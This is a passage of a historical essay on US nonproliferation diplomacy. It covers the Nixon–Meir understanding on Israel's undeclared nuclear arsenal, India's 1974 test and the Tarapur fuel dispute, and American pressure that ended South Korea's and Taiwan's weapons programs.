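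In April Kissinger, now national security adviser, ordered National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), a study whose title was itself secret. He left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Burr and Cohen (2014) suggest he may have done so because its director, Gerard Smith, might have sided with Laird. Kissinger had earlier told two of his staff that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere.

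The State Department and the Pentagon agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise not to make nuclear weapons. The State Department wanted to try persuasion first and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to press hard from the beginning. In July a paper for Nixon called it unrealistic to try to make Israel give up its whole program, and proposed trying to stop it from assembling complete bombs. Nixon had to decide whether to imply that he would withhold the Phantom jets, and whether to withhold them if necessary.

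David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, was willing to tolerate secret research if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons. But on July 14 he warned Laird that failing to use pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), Kissinger explained why it would be difficult to use the aircraft as leverage. Israel would not take Washington seriously unless it believed the United States would withhold something it badly needed (quoted in Israel365 News, *Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions*). But if the planes did not arrive, Israel's American supporters would demand to know why. The administration would probably lose the argument at home if it said nothing, but explaining its reasons would reveal the Israeli bomb. Kissinger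 thought public knowledge of the bomb "almost as dangerous as possession itself" because the Soviet Union might respond by arming the Arab states with nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*).

This is a serious objection to an open embargo, but a weaker one to a quiet delay. Kissinger still seems to have believed that the United States could use the Phantoms to get an agreement before delivering them. He also thought that Israel might be persuaded to sign the NPT because its loopholes would let weapons research continue. Nobody knows whether the memorandum, dated July 19, reached Nixon. It probably did not decide the matter, since Kissinger had already told Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, on July 16 that Nixon was "leery" of using the aircraft as leverage.

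Richardson and Packard met Rabin on July 29. They asked whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether "non-introduction" meant non-possession, and whether Israel would refrain from making or deploying Jericho missiles for three years. They refused to deliver the Phantoms in August, a month early, but did not threaten the sale. Rabin gave no substantive answers, and in late August he said the subject was difficult before an election. He suggested leaving it to Nixon and Meir.

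### The Nixon–Meir understanding

Nixon and Meir talked alone in the Oval Office on September 26, 1969. No record of the conversation is public, and Burr and Cohen think that neither country's national archives holds one. Nixon told Barbour that he had dictated an account. When Kissinger's staff asked for it, Kissinger wrote on their memo that he had "never seen" it.

Before Nixon met Meir, a State Department paper warned him that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb" and advised him to press her for a promise not to possess nuclear weapons. By October 7 Rabin had given Kissinger Israel's answers: it would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the NPT after the election, and would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972. In November Kissinger told Nixon that these answers provided a "rationale for standing down". On February 23, 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light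 of Nixon's conversation with Meir, Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to schedule a visit in June. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) reproduces most of this correspondence.

Cohen and Burr infer the terms of the bargain and call their reconstruction of the private talk "informed speculation". They think that Meir admitted, openly or tacitly, that Israel had the capability and promised not to test or announce it, and that Nixon agreed to end the pressure. The American retreat is well documented and Rabin linked it to the meeting, but the evidence for Meir's side of the exchange is mostly later papers and Israel's conduct. Meir never revealed what Nixon had said. Nixon later told CNN that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb.

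Rabin's assurance that Israel was not a nuclear power also suited both governments. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a bomb before 1967, so Israel could have untested bombs and still count as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Kissinger told Nixon that Israel would in effect be privately accepting the treaty's ban on making bombs. Given what the State Department had written in September, he can hardly have expected Israel to honour the ban.

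### Opacity and the aid laws

Specialists use the term opacity for the result, in which Israel has nuclear weapons but does not test them openly or acknowledge them. Its enemies believe the weapons exist and so may be deterred, while neighbouring governments face less pressure to match them than they would after a public test. The United States can promote the NPT without formally exempting Israel, although Arab and Iranian officials still complain of an exemption. American officials must also keep quiet to Congress. When a congressman asked in 1975 what the State Department knew, it refused to say that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced. After a leaked CIA report credited Israel with 10 to 20 weapons, Rabin, by then prime minister, repeated to his cabinet that Israel "is not a nuclear power", the JTA reported.

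Congress then passed the Symington amendment of 1976 and the Glenn amendment of 1977, which can end aid to countries that trade in enrichment or reprocessing technology. These laws might have forced the United States to end aid to Israel, but in their present form they cover only transfers on or after August 4, 1977, and Israel had obtained its French technology long before. Possession of a bomb does not trigger either law. However, the Glenn amendment penalises a non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes one, so a test would have endangered American aid as well as the understanding with Nixon.

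On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. The suspects were South Africa, Israel, or the two together. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb.

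The dispute has never been settled in public. A finding against Israel would have obliged Carter to cut aid or openly waive the penalty, only months after he had brokered Israel's peace treaty with Egypt. He therefore had good reason to welcome doubt, but that does not show that the panel invented it.

### Surrender or trade

The order of events in 1969 suggests that Washington simply gave up. Nixon had decided against using the aircraft as leverage ten weeks before he met Meir. Rabin had told Warnke in November 1968 that Israel's promise ruled out tests and announcements, so Meir conceded little by pledging to avoid both. Nixon stopped pressing Israel to sign the NPT or allow inspection visits. He got a promise about missile deployment, though American intelligence had already seen several finished launch sites.

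The case for a trade rests on what Kissinger thought was attainable. In his July memorandum he wrote that keeping Israel's bomb from becoming "an established international fact" might be close to what Washington really wanted. By that standard the policy has worked, since Israel has never announced a test or an arsenal. But Israel had already refrained from testing for nearly three years before the meeting, and nobody can say how much the understanding added. It probably made the restraint more durable, because a later Israeli government that wanted to declare its weapons would have had to break an understanding with its main arms supplier. Most likely, Nixon first conceded possession and then agreed to end American pressure in return for a silence that Israel was already inclined to keep.

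Later presidents renewed the assurance. Adam Entous reported in The New Yorker in 2018 that Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump had each signed a secret letter that Israeli leaders read as a promise not to press them to give up their arsenal. The letters reportedly did not mention nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2009) found that no single document describes the original accord.

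On May 4, 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, thirty House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro of Texas asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to end the US government's silence about Israel's nuclear weapons. Dawn reported that they wanted to know about Israel's warheads, its production of bomb material and the circumstances in which it would use the weapons. In the letter, published by Rep. Joaquin Castro's office (2026), they argued that American troops were fighting "side by side" with a country whose nuclear program the US government would not acknowledge, and that Congress had a duty to understand the nuclear balance. The Arms Control Association's *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (2026) calls this a rare congressional challenge. The letter had no legal force, and its signers made up about 7% of the House.

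## India's 1974 explosion and the dispute over Tarapur fuel, 1974–1983

Unlike Israel, which has avoided an open test, India exploded a nuclear device under the Thar Desert on May 18, 1974, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium almost certainly came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor near Bombay, according to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group*, which American officials wrote within two weeks of the test.

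CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant to fuel it. The reactor used heavy water, which contains the heavier hydrogen isotope deuterium, to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. The United States had agreed in 1956 to supply the heavy water. CIRUS was not under international safeguards, and India had its own reprocessing plant nearby.

The American contract limited the heavy water to research and use "for peaceful purposes", which India took to include peaceful explosions. This reading had some basis, since the United States had itself studied nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours, and the NPT promises its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. The United States objected that nobody can tell such a device from a bomb. In 1970 the State Department told India that it would not regard the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as peaceful.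 Indian officials replied that they could use the plutonium freely for a peaceful explosion, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. The American notice could not amend the contract without India's agreement, which India had never given, but India knew four years before its test that Washington would object.

On the day of the explosion, David Schneider, the second-ranking American diplomat in New Delhi, cabled that there would be "a problem" with the Indian government if the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor. His cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), also reviewed what Indian officials had said in public about nuclear explosives. They had admitted only to studying them, and he found "no dissimulation". In testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor,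 accused the Indian ambassador of lying after the explosion when he called the bomb entirely Indian in material, technology and personnel. The State Department had reason to doubt the Indian account from the first day, as Schneider's cable shows, but it at first supported that account and later had to retract.

### Kissinger's silence and Canada's cutoff

The test surprised Washington, partly because few people there had been looking for it. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), State Department analysts warned in January 1972 that India could probably hide its preparations because American intelligence gave the subject only modest priority. That August, an interagency estimate put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". A later review concluded that the estimate's own findings justified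 odds of 60-40 that it had. In September 1972, officials sent Kissinger a study of ways to discourage a test, but it went no further.

Canada had taken the risk more seriously than the United States. Its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had directly warned the Indians not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The American warning of 1970 came from the State Department, and the White House never concerned itself with the matter. After the test, Canada suspended all nuclear cooperation with India and asked other governments to do the same. Japan condemned the explosion and considered cutting its economic aid.

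Kissinger heard the news in the Middle East. In a May 19 cable to his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that organising a worldwide reaction would be "highly unwise". He argued that a protest would antagonise India for no benefit, because the test must have come out of a long-term program. He thought American "breastbeating" would have only a marginal effect on other countries' programs, and that the urge to protest came from a habit of making foreign policy for the domestic record. Officials were to say that the United States opposed proliferation only if asked. According to Frontline's *Kissinger and India's Bomb*, the administration rejected a stronger draft statement.

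He was probably right that a protest would not change India's mind, but his own officials disagreed with him about the effect on other countries. They warned in a paper that if the United States did nothing after Canada had acted, other governments would conclude that it no longer took proliferation seriously. The head of the IAEA had already expressed concern. The officials' options ranged from doing almost nothing to refusing to renew economic aid. One of the milder options was to ask for tighter guarantees on the American uranium that fuelled the power station at Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay. Later in 1974 Washington obtained a written commitment from India to use the fuel only for the station, and the shipments continued.

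The Soviet Union had privately tried to discourage the test, but it did not criticise India afterwards, and it supplied fuel and equipment when Canada cut India off.

### New rules for exporters

A single supplier could accomplish little if a buyer could turn to another. In 1975 seven exporting countries, including the United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export conditions. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The guidelines it published in 1978 required buyers to accept safeguards on what they imported and to promise not to use it in any nuclear explosive, whatever the purpose, which closed the gap in the CIRUS contract. The guidelines also asked exporters to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group did not require full-scope safeguards until 1992, and it exempted India from that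 requirement in 2008.

Congress went further on its own with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on March 10, 1978. The act added section 128 to the Atomic Energy Act, which barred exports of reactors and nuclear fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards. The House committee that considered the bill wrote that India and South Africa would be most affected.

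The Carter administration supported full-scope safeguards as a goal but opposed a fixed deadline for them. Some countries had built expensive reactors because Washington had promised to fuel them, and officials feared that these buyers would look for other suppliers or make their own fuel. Joseph Nye of the State Department called the deadline a "guillotine". The final act gave countries up to two years to negotiate. After that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues export licences, had to reject applications from countries without full-scope safeguards. The President could overrule the NRC on much the same grounds as he could waive a section 129 cutoff, and Congress again had 60 days to object.

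Scholars disagree about why the Indian test affected American policy so much. In Saunders and colleagues' discussion of Nicholas Miller's book, Miller argues that the test strengthened fears of a chain reaction among other states. Andrew Coe replies that it may simply have revealed gaps in the existing rules. The interagency paper partly supports both views. It said the explosion would not by itself lead other countries to build bombs, though it would make the decision easier, and it cited CIRUS as evidence that safeguards mattered. The new law and the NSG's guidelines fit Coe's explanation better, since they mainly address the kind of loophole India had used.

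### The contract for Tarapur

Tarapur had two American-supplied power reactors that ran on low-enriched uranium, which India did not make. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the fuel for the reactors' expected life of 30 years. India promised to use only American fuel there, to accept safeguards on it, not to reprocess it without American agreement, and not to use it for "atomic weapons" or any other military purpose. The United States had also financed the station with a 40-year loan of $72 million at 0.75 percent interest. India had repaid $11 million of it by 1980.

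The 1978 act thus put a new condition on a promise made 15 years earlier. India had accepted safeguards at Tarapur and at other plants with foreign material, but it had plants of its own that no inspector visited. It said it would open those to inspection when every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same. India also held that its obligations under the 1963 agreement would end if the American fuel deliveries stopped, and that it would then be free to reprocess the fuel it had already used.

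That was a serious threat, because the United States had delivered more than 200 tons of fuel, and the used fuel contained over 1,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so India had enough for about 125. Rowen called the used fuel a hostage and the Indian position blackmail. He pointed out that giving in would not end the problem, since the agreement ran out in 1993, when India would have two tons of plutonium and, in its own view, no obligations.

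India had a better legal case over the fuel than over the CIRUS plutonium. NRC commissioner Joseph Hendrie told the Senate that India regarded the 1963 agreement as a binding contract made in good faith by both sides. A government can't normally escape such a promise by passing a domestic law. But the United States had promised only to keep the reactors running, not to build up India's fuel stocks. Victor Gilinsky, another commissioner, calculated that India had enough fuel to last until the beginning of 1983. The State Department replied that Tarapur had almost run out of fresh fuel by August 1979 and that India had been running the reactors below capacity to save it. The two claims are easier to reconcile if one counts the fuel already in the reactors or assumes that they would keep running at reduced power.

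### Carter's order and the vote in Congress

The NRC approved a fuel shipment in March 1979, when Morarji Desai was prime minister. John Ahearne, who was the NRC's chairman by 1980, voted for it because he thought Desai had turned India away from nuclear weapons. Indira Gandhi, who had ordered the 1974 test, returned to office in January 1980 and refused to rule out more "peaceful" experiments.

By then the NRC had two more fuel applications, for a total of 39,718 kg of uranium, which India's agent had filed in September 1978 and August 1979. Both were filed before the deadline of September 10, 1979, but the act also applied to earlier applications if the first export "would occur" after March 10, 1980. The State Department argued that this referred to the exporter's planned shipping date, so that India would not suffer for American delays. The NRC's general counsel called that position "not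 defensible". If it were correct, he wrote, South Africa could receive highly enriched uranium years later under a 1975 application.

On May 16, 1980, the NRC voted 4–0 to refuse the licences. The fifth commissioner was absent but would have agreed. The commission sent the case to Carter and said it was making no recommendation.

Carter ordered the shipment on June 19. He told Congress, in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), that refusing would set back non-proliferation because India could claim that the United States had broken the agreement and so released India from its promise not to reprocess. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told senators that the shipment would preserve India's obligations for another year or two, which the administration could use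 for talks. He insisted that it would not set a precedent, because both applications fell within the grace period.

Rowen suggested that Congress approve the fuel only if India returned the used fuel, and that Washington forgive part of the Tarapur loan in exchange for the plutonium. The plan would have dealt with the danger directly, but it needed India's consent, and an earlier attempt had stalled over a shortage of shipping casks. Rowen was less worried than Christopher about the Soviet Union taking over as supplier, because Moscow usually required its customers to send used fuel back.

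The foreign affairs committees of both houses voted to block the shipment, and on September 18 the full House did the same, 298 to 98. Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, and on September 24 the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow the shipment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. According to ThePrint, 31 Democrats and 17 Republicans made up the 48. Opponents said the sale would encourage other countries to refuse inspections, and supporters said Congress was punishing India for its ties to Moscow.

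In 1980 a concurrent resolution was still enough to block the shipment, so it would have been stopped if two of the 48 senators had changed sides. Carter told Congress that he doubted this was constitutional, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha* supported his view three years later. Under the present rules, his opponents would have needed 63 of the 94 senators who voted to block the shipment.

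### Why the leverage was weak

The United States had little to withhold from India except the fuel. It had no alliance with India and no troops there. Nixon had favored Pakistan in the 1971 war, and Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing that year suggested that India could not count on American help against China. India signed a friendship treaty with Moscow the same year. The only financial threat American officials could make in 1974 was that they would no longer be willing to renew economic aid. In 1980 the Soviet Union sold India $1.6 billion of arms on generous credit, a deal Washington could not easily match.

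Even the fuel gave the United States doubtful leverage. India needed it for electricity, but it already held the material from past deliveries, and every new shipment added to the stock it could threaten to reprocess. India could also get plutonium for bombs from the CIRUS reactor, which did not use American fuel. Withholding fuel could therefore make electricity scarcer around Bombay without much hindering the weapons program.

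The dispute continued after the Senate's vote because the act clearly covered later applications and India still refused full-scope safeguards. When Gandhi visited Washington in July 1982, she and President Ronald Reagan agreed that France would supply the fuel instead and that the safeguards at Tarapur would stay in place. France could do this because neither its own policy nor the NSG's guidelines then required full-scope safeguards. The arrangement spared Reagan another fight in Congress and let the United States avoid openly breaking its contract.

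India kept getting fuel for Tarapur without opening its other plants to inspectors. It did not promise to give up nuclear explosions, and it tested again in 1998. But it faced years of uncertain fuel deliveries and lost Canadian help. The United States kept Tarapur under inspection and avoided a break with India, but it did not get the full-scope safeguards that the act required. Because it no longer supplied the fuel, it could not use deliveries to press for those safeguards.

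## Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, 1974–1988

India had used a research reactor and a small reprocessing plant to make its device. Within months of the Indian test, American officials found that South Korea was trying to buy the same kinds of facilities. South Korea, unlike India, relied on the United States for its defence and for its first power reactors. Taiwan was in much the same position. Washington stopped both programs, but had to press each government more than once.

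### The troop withdrawal and the plan for a bomb

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in South Korea, and the 7th Infantry Division left the following year. Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled the country since the early 1960s, objected strongly. He had sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam and had watched Washington respond cautiously to North Korean provocations in 1968 and 1969. Burr cites the historian Se Young Jang, who identifies the withdrawal as a major catalyst for Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons.

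Park's secret effort was known as Project 890. Burr dates it to the early 1970s, but according to a CIA report summarised by the Nautilus Institute, Park authorised work on weapons technology in late 1974. The dates may refer to different stages. South Korean records that could settle the question may not exist, because nobody is sure what happened to Park's papers after his assassination in 1979.

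South Korea planned to use plutonium. According to Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, it would buy heavy-water reactors from Canada, including an NRX-type research reactor, and reprocessing technology from France. These suppliers made sense because a 1956 agreement barred South Korea from reprocessing American fuel without American consent. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, which Seoul could buy elsewhere, so their used fuel could fall outside that restriction. The NRX was also the model for India's CIRUS reactor.

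According to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), South Korea sought a reprocessing plant from two American companies and a Japanese one in January 1972, but American opposition discouraged the attempt. In May it began talks with the French atomic energy commission, and on April 12, 1975, it signed a contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles.

South Korea joined the NPT that same month. The treaty still allowed it to reprocess under safeguards and to withdraw on three months' notice. Jang, in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, argues that Canada applied the decisive pressure by making ratification a condition of selling power reactors. Park approved ratification on March 7, before Washington had pressed him seriously. His officials still hoped to buy an NRX, but Canadian records show that Ottawa already considered a sale unlikely,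 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

### What Washington knew

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. The embassy had little evidence, which included a foreign ministry official's statement that the defence ministry and the Korean CIA opposed ratifying the NPT. By November Kissinger's aides had better information. They reported that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977, and a French diplomat confirmed that his country was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. The National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017) credits Richard Lawless, a CIA officer, with discovering the secret programme.

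The November report said South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated safeguards, while an interagency study in January 1975 said it could have weapons and missiles within ten years. Under either estimate, Washington had time to act. South Korea had not yet signed the contract for its reprocessing plant, whereas Israel was already building its reactor at Dimona when American officials worked out what it was.

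In March 1975 the State Department told the embassy in Seoul that its objective was to discourage the program and keep sensitive technology out of South Korea. The ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised against "pussy-footing" and asked for an approach that was "direct, early, and firm". The department preferred to begin with the legal position. It asked Seoul to confirm that the United States could veto the reprocessing of fuel from American reactors, and Seoul did so that summer. The department also consulted Canada and France before objecting to the reprocessing plant.

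Kissinger hesitated, and some of his officials wondered whether he thought their plan put too much pressure on an ally that already doubted the United States. Saigon had fallen in April, and in June Park told The Washington Post that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. In a paper published by the National Security Archive, the State Department argued that the plant could itself weaken American public support for defending South Korea.

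Lodal and Elliott, of the National Security Council staff, made a more basic objection. They pointed out that stopping the French plant would not remove Park's reasons for wanting a bomb, and that Washington could not give him the long-term nuclear guarantees he felt he needed. But *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* also predicted that if he went ahead, North Korea would press its allies for a similar capability, and China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory.

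### The reactor loan and the first refusals

The threat that the administration found easiest to use came from Congress. The Export-Import Bank wanted to lend South Korea the money for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor. Several members of Congress worried about the French plant, and a paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive concluded that the bank probably could not make the loan unless Congress received some assurance that Seoul had cancelled the plant. Sneider could therefore warn the Koreans about what Congress would do, which was less provocative than announcing a presidential penalty.

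In late August Kissinger approved the approach, and Sneider asked the science minister, Choe Hyung-sup, to cancel the plant. Sneider offered American support for a multinational plant in East Asia if countries there agreed that it made commercial sense. Choe said he was surprised and called the French plant a "learning tool". Other Korean officials offered to open it to American inspectors. But Myron Kratzer of the State Department later told a Korean visitor that Washington was less worried about the quality of the safeguards than about having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all.

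Sneider soon became less eager for confrontation. In a September 4 cable released by the National Security Archive, he reported that the deputy prime minister had warned him of a "very serious confrontation" with Park if he persisted. Korean officials were so afraid of Park's reaction that they had not yet told him about the American request. Sneider wanted to wait for an official answer and then look for a compromise. He thought the United States could monitor the plant and would have other chances to stop a weapons program if it got too far.

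On September 8, the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused to cancel the French reprocessing plant and asked why Washington accepted reprocessing in Japan, which had not yet joined the NPT. Sneider replied that Seoul was risking the Kori-2 loan and perhaps all American support for its nuclear energy program. Later that month, according to The Korea Times (2008), the Americans offered to let South Korea have its Canadian reactor if it gave up the French plant.

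The comparison with Japan troubled the Americans throughout. They answered, reasonably, that Japan had a much larger nuclear industry and had made its plans years earlier, when reprocessing looked more economical. Sneider added, more candidly, that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the heavily armed border with North Korea. The Koreans were right that Washington was treating two allies differently over the same technology, which made the request harder for Park to accept.

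In October Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll met the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, who argued that the plant was too small to make material for weapons. Ingersoll replied that it could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm called this point "devastating" and admitted that his government might have to cancel. His superiors disagreed, and on October 23 Lho told Sneider that cancellation was impossible "at this stage".

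### The escalation of December 1975

Kissinger's advisers Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, believed that Park was at least partly bluffing and expected Washington to back down. They recommended asking again in Kissinger's name and telling Seoul that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million in reactor credits.

Their plan also ruled out stopping fuel supplies under existing contracts, ending all private nuclear trade or threatening the security relationship. The United States would say that cancelling the plant was important for sustaining the two countries' overall relationship, but it would not say that American troops might leave, which Park could infer himself.

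Some officials opposed the plan. The State Department's science bureau thought Park might not have firmly decided to build a weapon. It doubted how far Washington could legitimately press an NPT member to abandon a small plant that appeared consistent with peaceful purposes, and it was prepared to accept the plant under close American supervision. Sneider wanted a moratorium on construction, and he wanted to tell Seoul that Washington understood its interest in a future nuclear option. Habib and Lord rejected any such acknowledgement but kept an unconditional five-year moratorium in reserve. On December 2 Kissinger chose stronger pressure and postponed a decision on the moratorium.

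Sneider then saw the prime minister on December 8. The next day Philip Habib, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, met Park and afterwards urged Park's chief aide, Kim Chong-yom, to cancel the contract, according to the State Department's *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975). On December 10 Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications". Meanwhile Washington asked Canada to make a parallel approach in Seoul and told France about the new effort, as Lord and Miller (1975) had outlined in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*.

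A South Korean vice minister, Yi, responded by asking exactly how much nuclear help the United States would provide. Kissinger thought Seoul might be reconsidering, but he also suspected it was stalling and would leave the plant merely "deferred". On December 19, he instructed Sneider to go directly to Park unless Seoul agreed to cancel the plant (State Department, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, 1975). Sneider was to ask whether South Korea would risk both the American offer of help and the two countries' "mutuality of interest". This warning covered more than the loss of a loan, but it still did not mention troops.

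Kissinger also said the United States would explore a plant for making reactor fuel in South Korea, but before discussing details, it wanted Seoul's assurance that it would cancel the French plant. Otherwise Seoul could keep asking for more, or call the American offer inadequate and keep the French plant. Sneider could still offer Park something to help him save face. Kissinger added that Washington did not wish to push French companies out of the rest of the South Korean nuclear market, because he didn't want Paris to suspect a commercial motive while it was cooperating.

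By January 14, Deputy Prime Minister Nam was telling Sneider that his government had come a long way toward reversing its position. Nam asked for more time and more than one round of talks with an American delegation due that month. Sneider replied that one round should be enough. He thought prompt cancellation would open the way to American cooperation and remove any difficulty with Canada, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). South Korea cancelled the contract before the end of January. Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

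### How much France mattered

France had told the Americans in 1975 that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that it would not object if Seoul cancelled, provided the company recovered its costs. This left the decision to Seoul and spared President Giscard d'Estaing a quarrel with the Gaullists in his government, who wanted to export nuclear technology.

Choi and Lee give France a larger role. They find that President Giscard held up approval of the project while the atomic energy commission and the company continued to promote it. At a meeting in Japan on December 10–12, the company told a senior Korean nuclear official that Giscard doubted South Korea's peaceful intentions. When further assurances failed to end the delay, Seoul concluded that it had nothing more to gain from France.

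Choi and Lee connect Giscard's attitude to his hope of getting more American help with French missiles. That hope gave him a motive, but the evidence does not establish a bargain. If American missile technology had changed French export policy in general, it should also have affected the sale to Pakistan, which his government was still defending in March 1976. Giscard probably treated the South Korean sale differently because Seoul depended on Washington, so he could expect the Koreans to cancel it themselves.

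### Carter's troop plan and the end under Chun

South Korea got little in return for cancelling the French contract. American and South Korean nuclear officials held talks in February and June 1976, but the two governments did not revise their nuclear agreement. The weapons program also continued after the cancellation. According to the CIA report, Park suspended it only in December 1976, under immense American pressure. In his history of the two Koreas, the journalist Don Oberdorfer gives an example of that pressure. In May 1976, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned that Washington would review the entire relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons. This was the wider threat that Habib and Lord had excluded.

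A month after the suspension, Jimmy Carter took office determined to withdraw American ground forces from South Korea. His plan was one reason some weapons-related research continued. Carter's senior advisers resisted the withdrawal. When the two presidents met in June 1979, Park lectured Carter on the danger from the North and asked him to imagine Soviet divisions in Baltimore, according to History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*. Carter suspended the withdrawal a few weeks later. Park's intelligence chief assassinated Park that October.

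Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power after Park's death, needed American recognition more than Park had. He cut back the missile program, merged the country's nuclear research institutes and left the word "atomic" out of the merged institute's name. In February 1981 President Ronald Reagan received him at the White House and assured him that American troops would stay in South Korea. Chun had gained both recognition and protection, and a bomb project would have endangered them, though the two leaders may not have made an explicit trade.

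### Taiwan

Taiwan was an American treaty ally until the end of 1979. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, Taiwan began working toward nuclear weapons after China's 1964 nuclear test, and a CIA estimate linked that test to the founding of the military research institute where the program started. The earliest declassified sign that Washington knew about the effort dates from June 1966.

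Canada sold Taiwan a heavy-water research reactor similar to CIRUS, which began operating in 1973. The reactor gave Taiwan a source of plutonium, but Taiwan still needed a way to extract it. It tried to buy a reprocessing plant from West Germany, but American objections ended the deal. Its scientists continued with smaller facilities of their own.

In 1976 Washington confronted Premier Chiang Ching-kuo about this work, and in September he promised that Taiwan would not develop reprocessing facilities. The next year IAEA inspectors detected attempts to use the research reactor's spent fuel outside the site, in violation of safeguards, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). The Americans also learned that Taiwan had been in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

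The State Department responded with much more specific demands, described in an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Taiwan was to shut the reactor down, redirect its nuclear research toward electric power and agree on how to dispose of the spent fuel. Earlier protests had gone to the foreign ministry, but the department sent these demands directly to Chiang and even drafted the reply it wanted him to send. He accepted the basic demands in April 1977.

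Another inspection team came in 1978, and Washington confronted the Taiwanese again. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* observes that even an ally as dependent as Taiwan kept American officials unsure whether it had really stopped. Taiwan could do this more easily because Chiang's pledge covered reprocessing facilities and did not require him to admit that a weapons program existed. Scientists could move to other research and describe it as civilian, and American inspectors then had to find the new work before diplomats could object to it.

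American policy also gave Taiwan more reason to want a bomb. The United States recognised Beijing on January 1, 1979, and a year later ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, withdrawing its formal promise of protection. Washington still sold the island arms and reactor fuel, so it kept much of its leverage. The research reactor was running again, and weapons work resumed in the 1980s.

This time the CIA had a source inside the program. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, had been passing it information for several years, and in January 1988 the agency brought him and his family to the United States. Chiang, who had become president in 1978, died on January 13, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the reactor permanently. Lee did so that year. He was new to office and the Americans had a senior witness, so a denial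 would have been hard to sustain. Some Taiwanese regard Chang as a traitor who deprived the island of its best deterrent. Chang has said he wanted to prevent a disastrous war with China.

### Threats, protection, suppliers and spies

The loan threat alone did not persuade Seoul in the autumn of 1975. Seoul refused in September and again in October, although it knew that Kori-2 was at risk. Its position changed only after a week in December in which the Americans broadened and repeated their warnings and the French company revealed that Giscard was holding up the plant. Historians therefore have difficulty separating the effect of American coercion from that of French delay.

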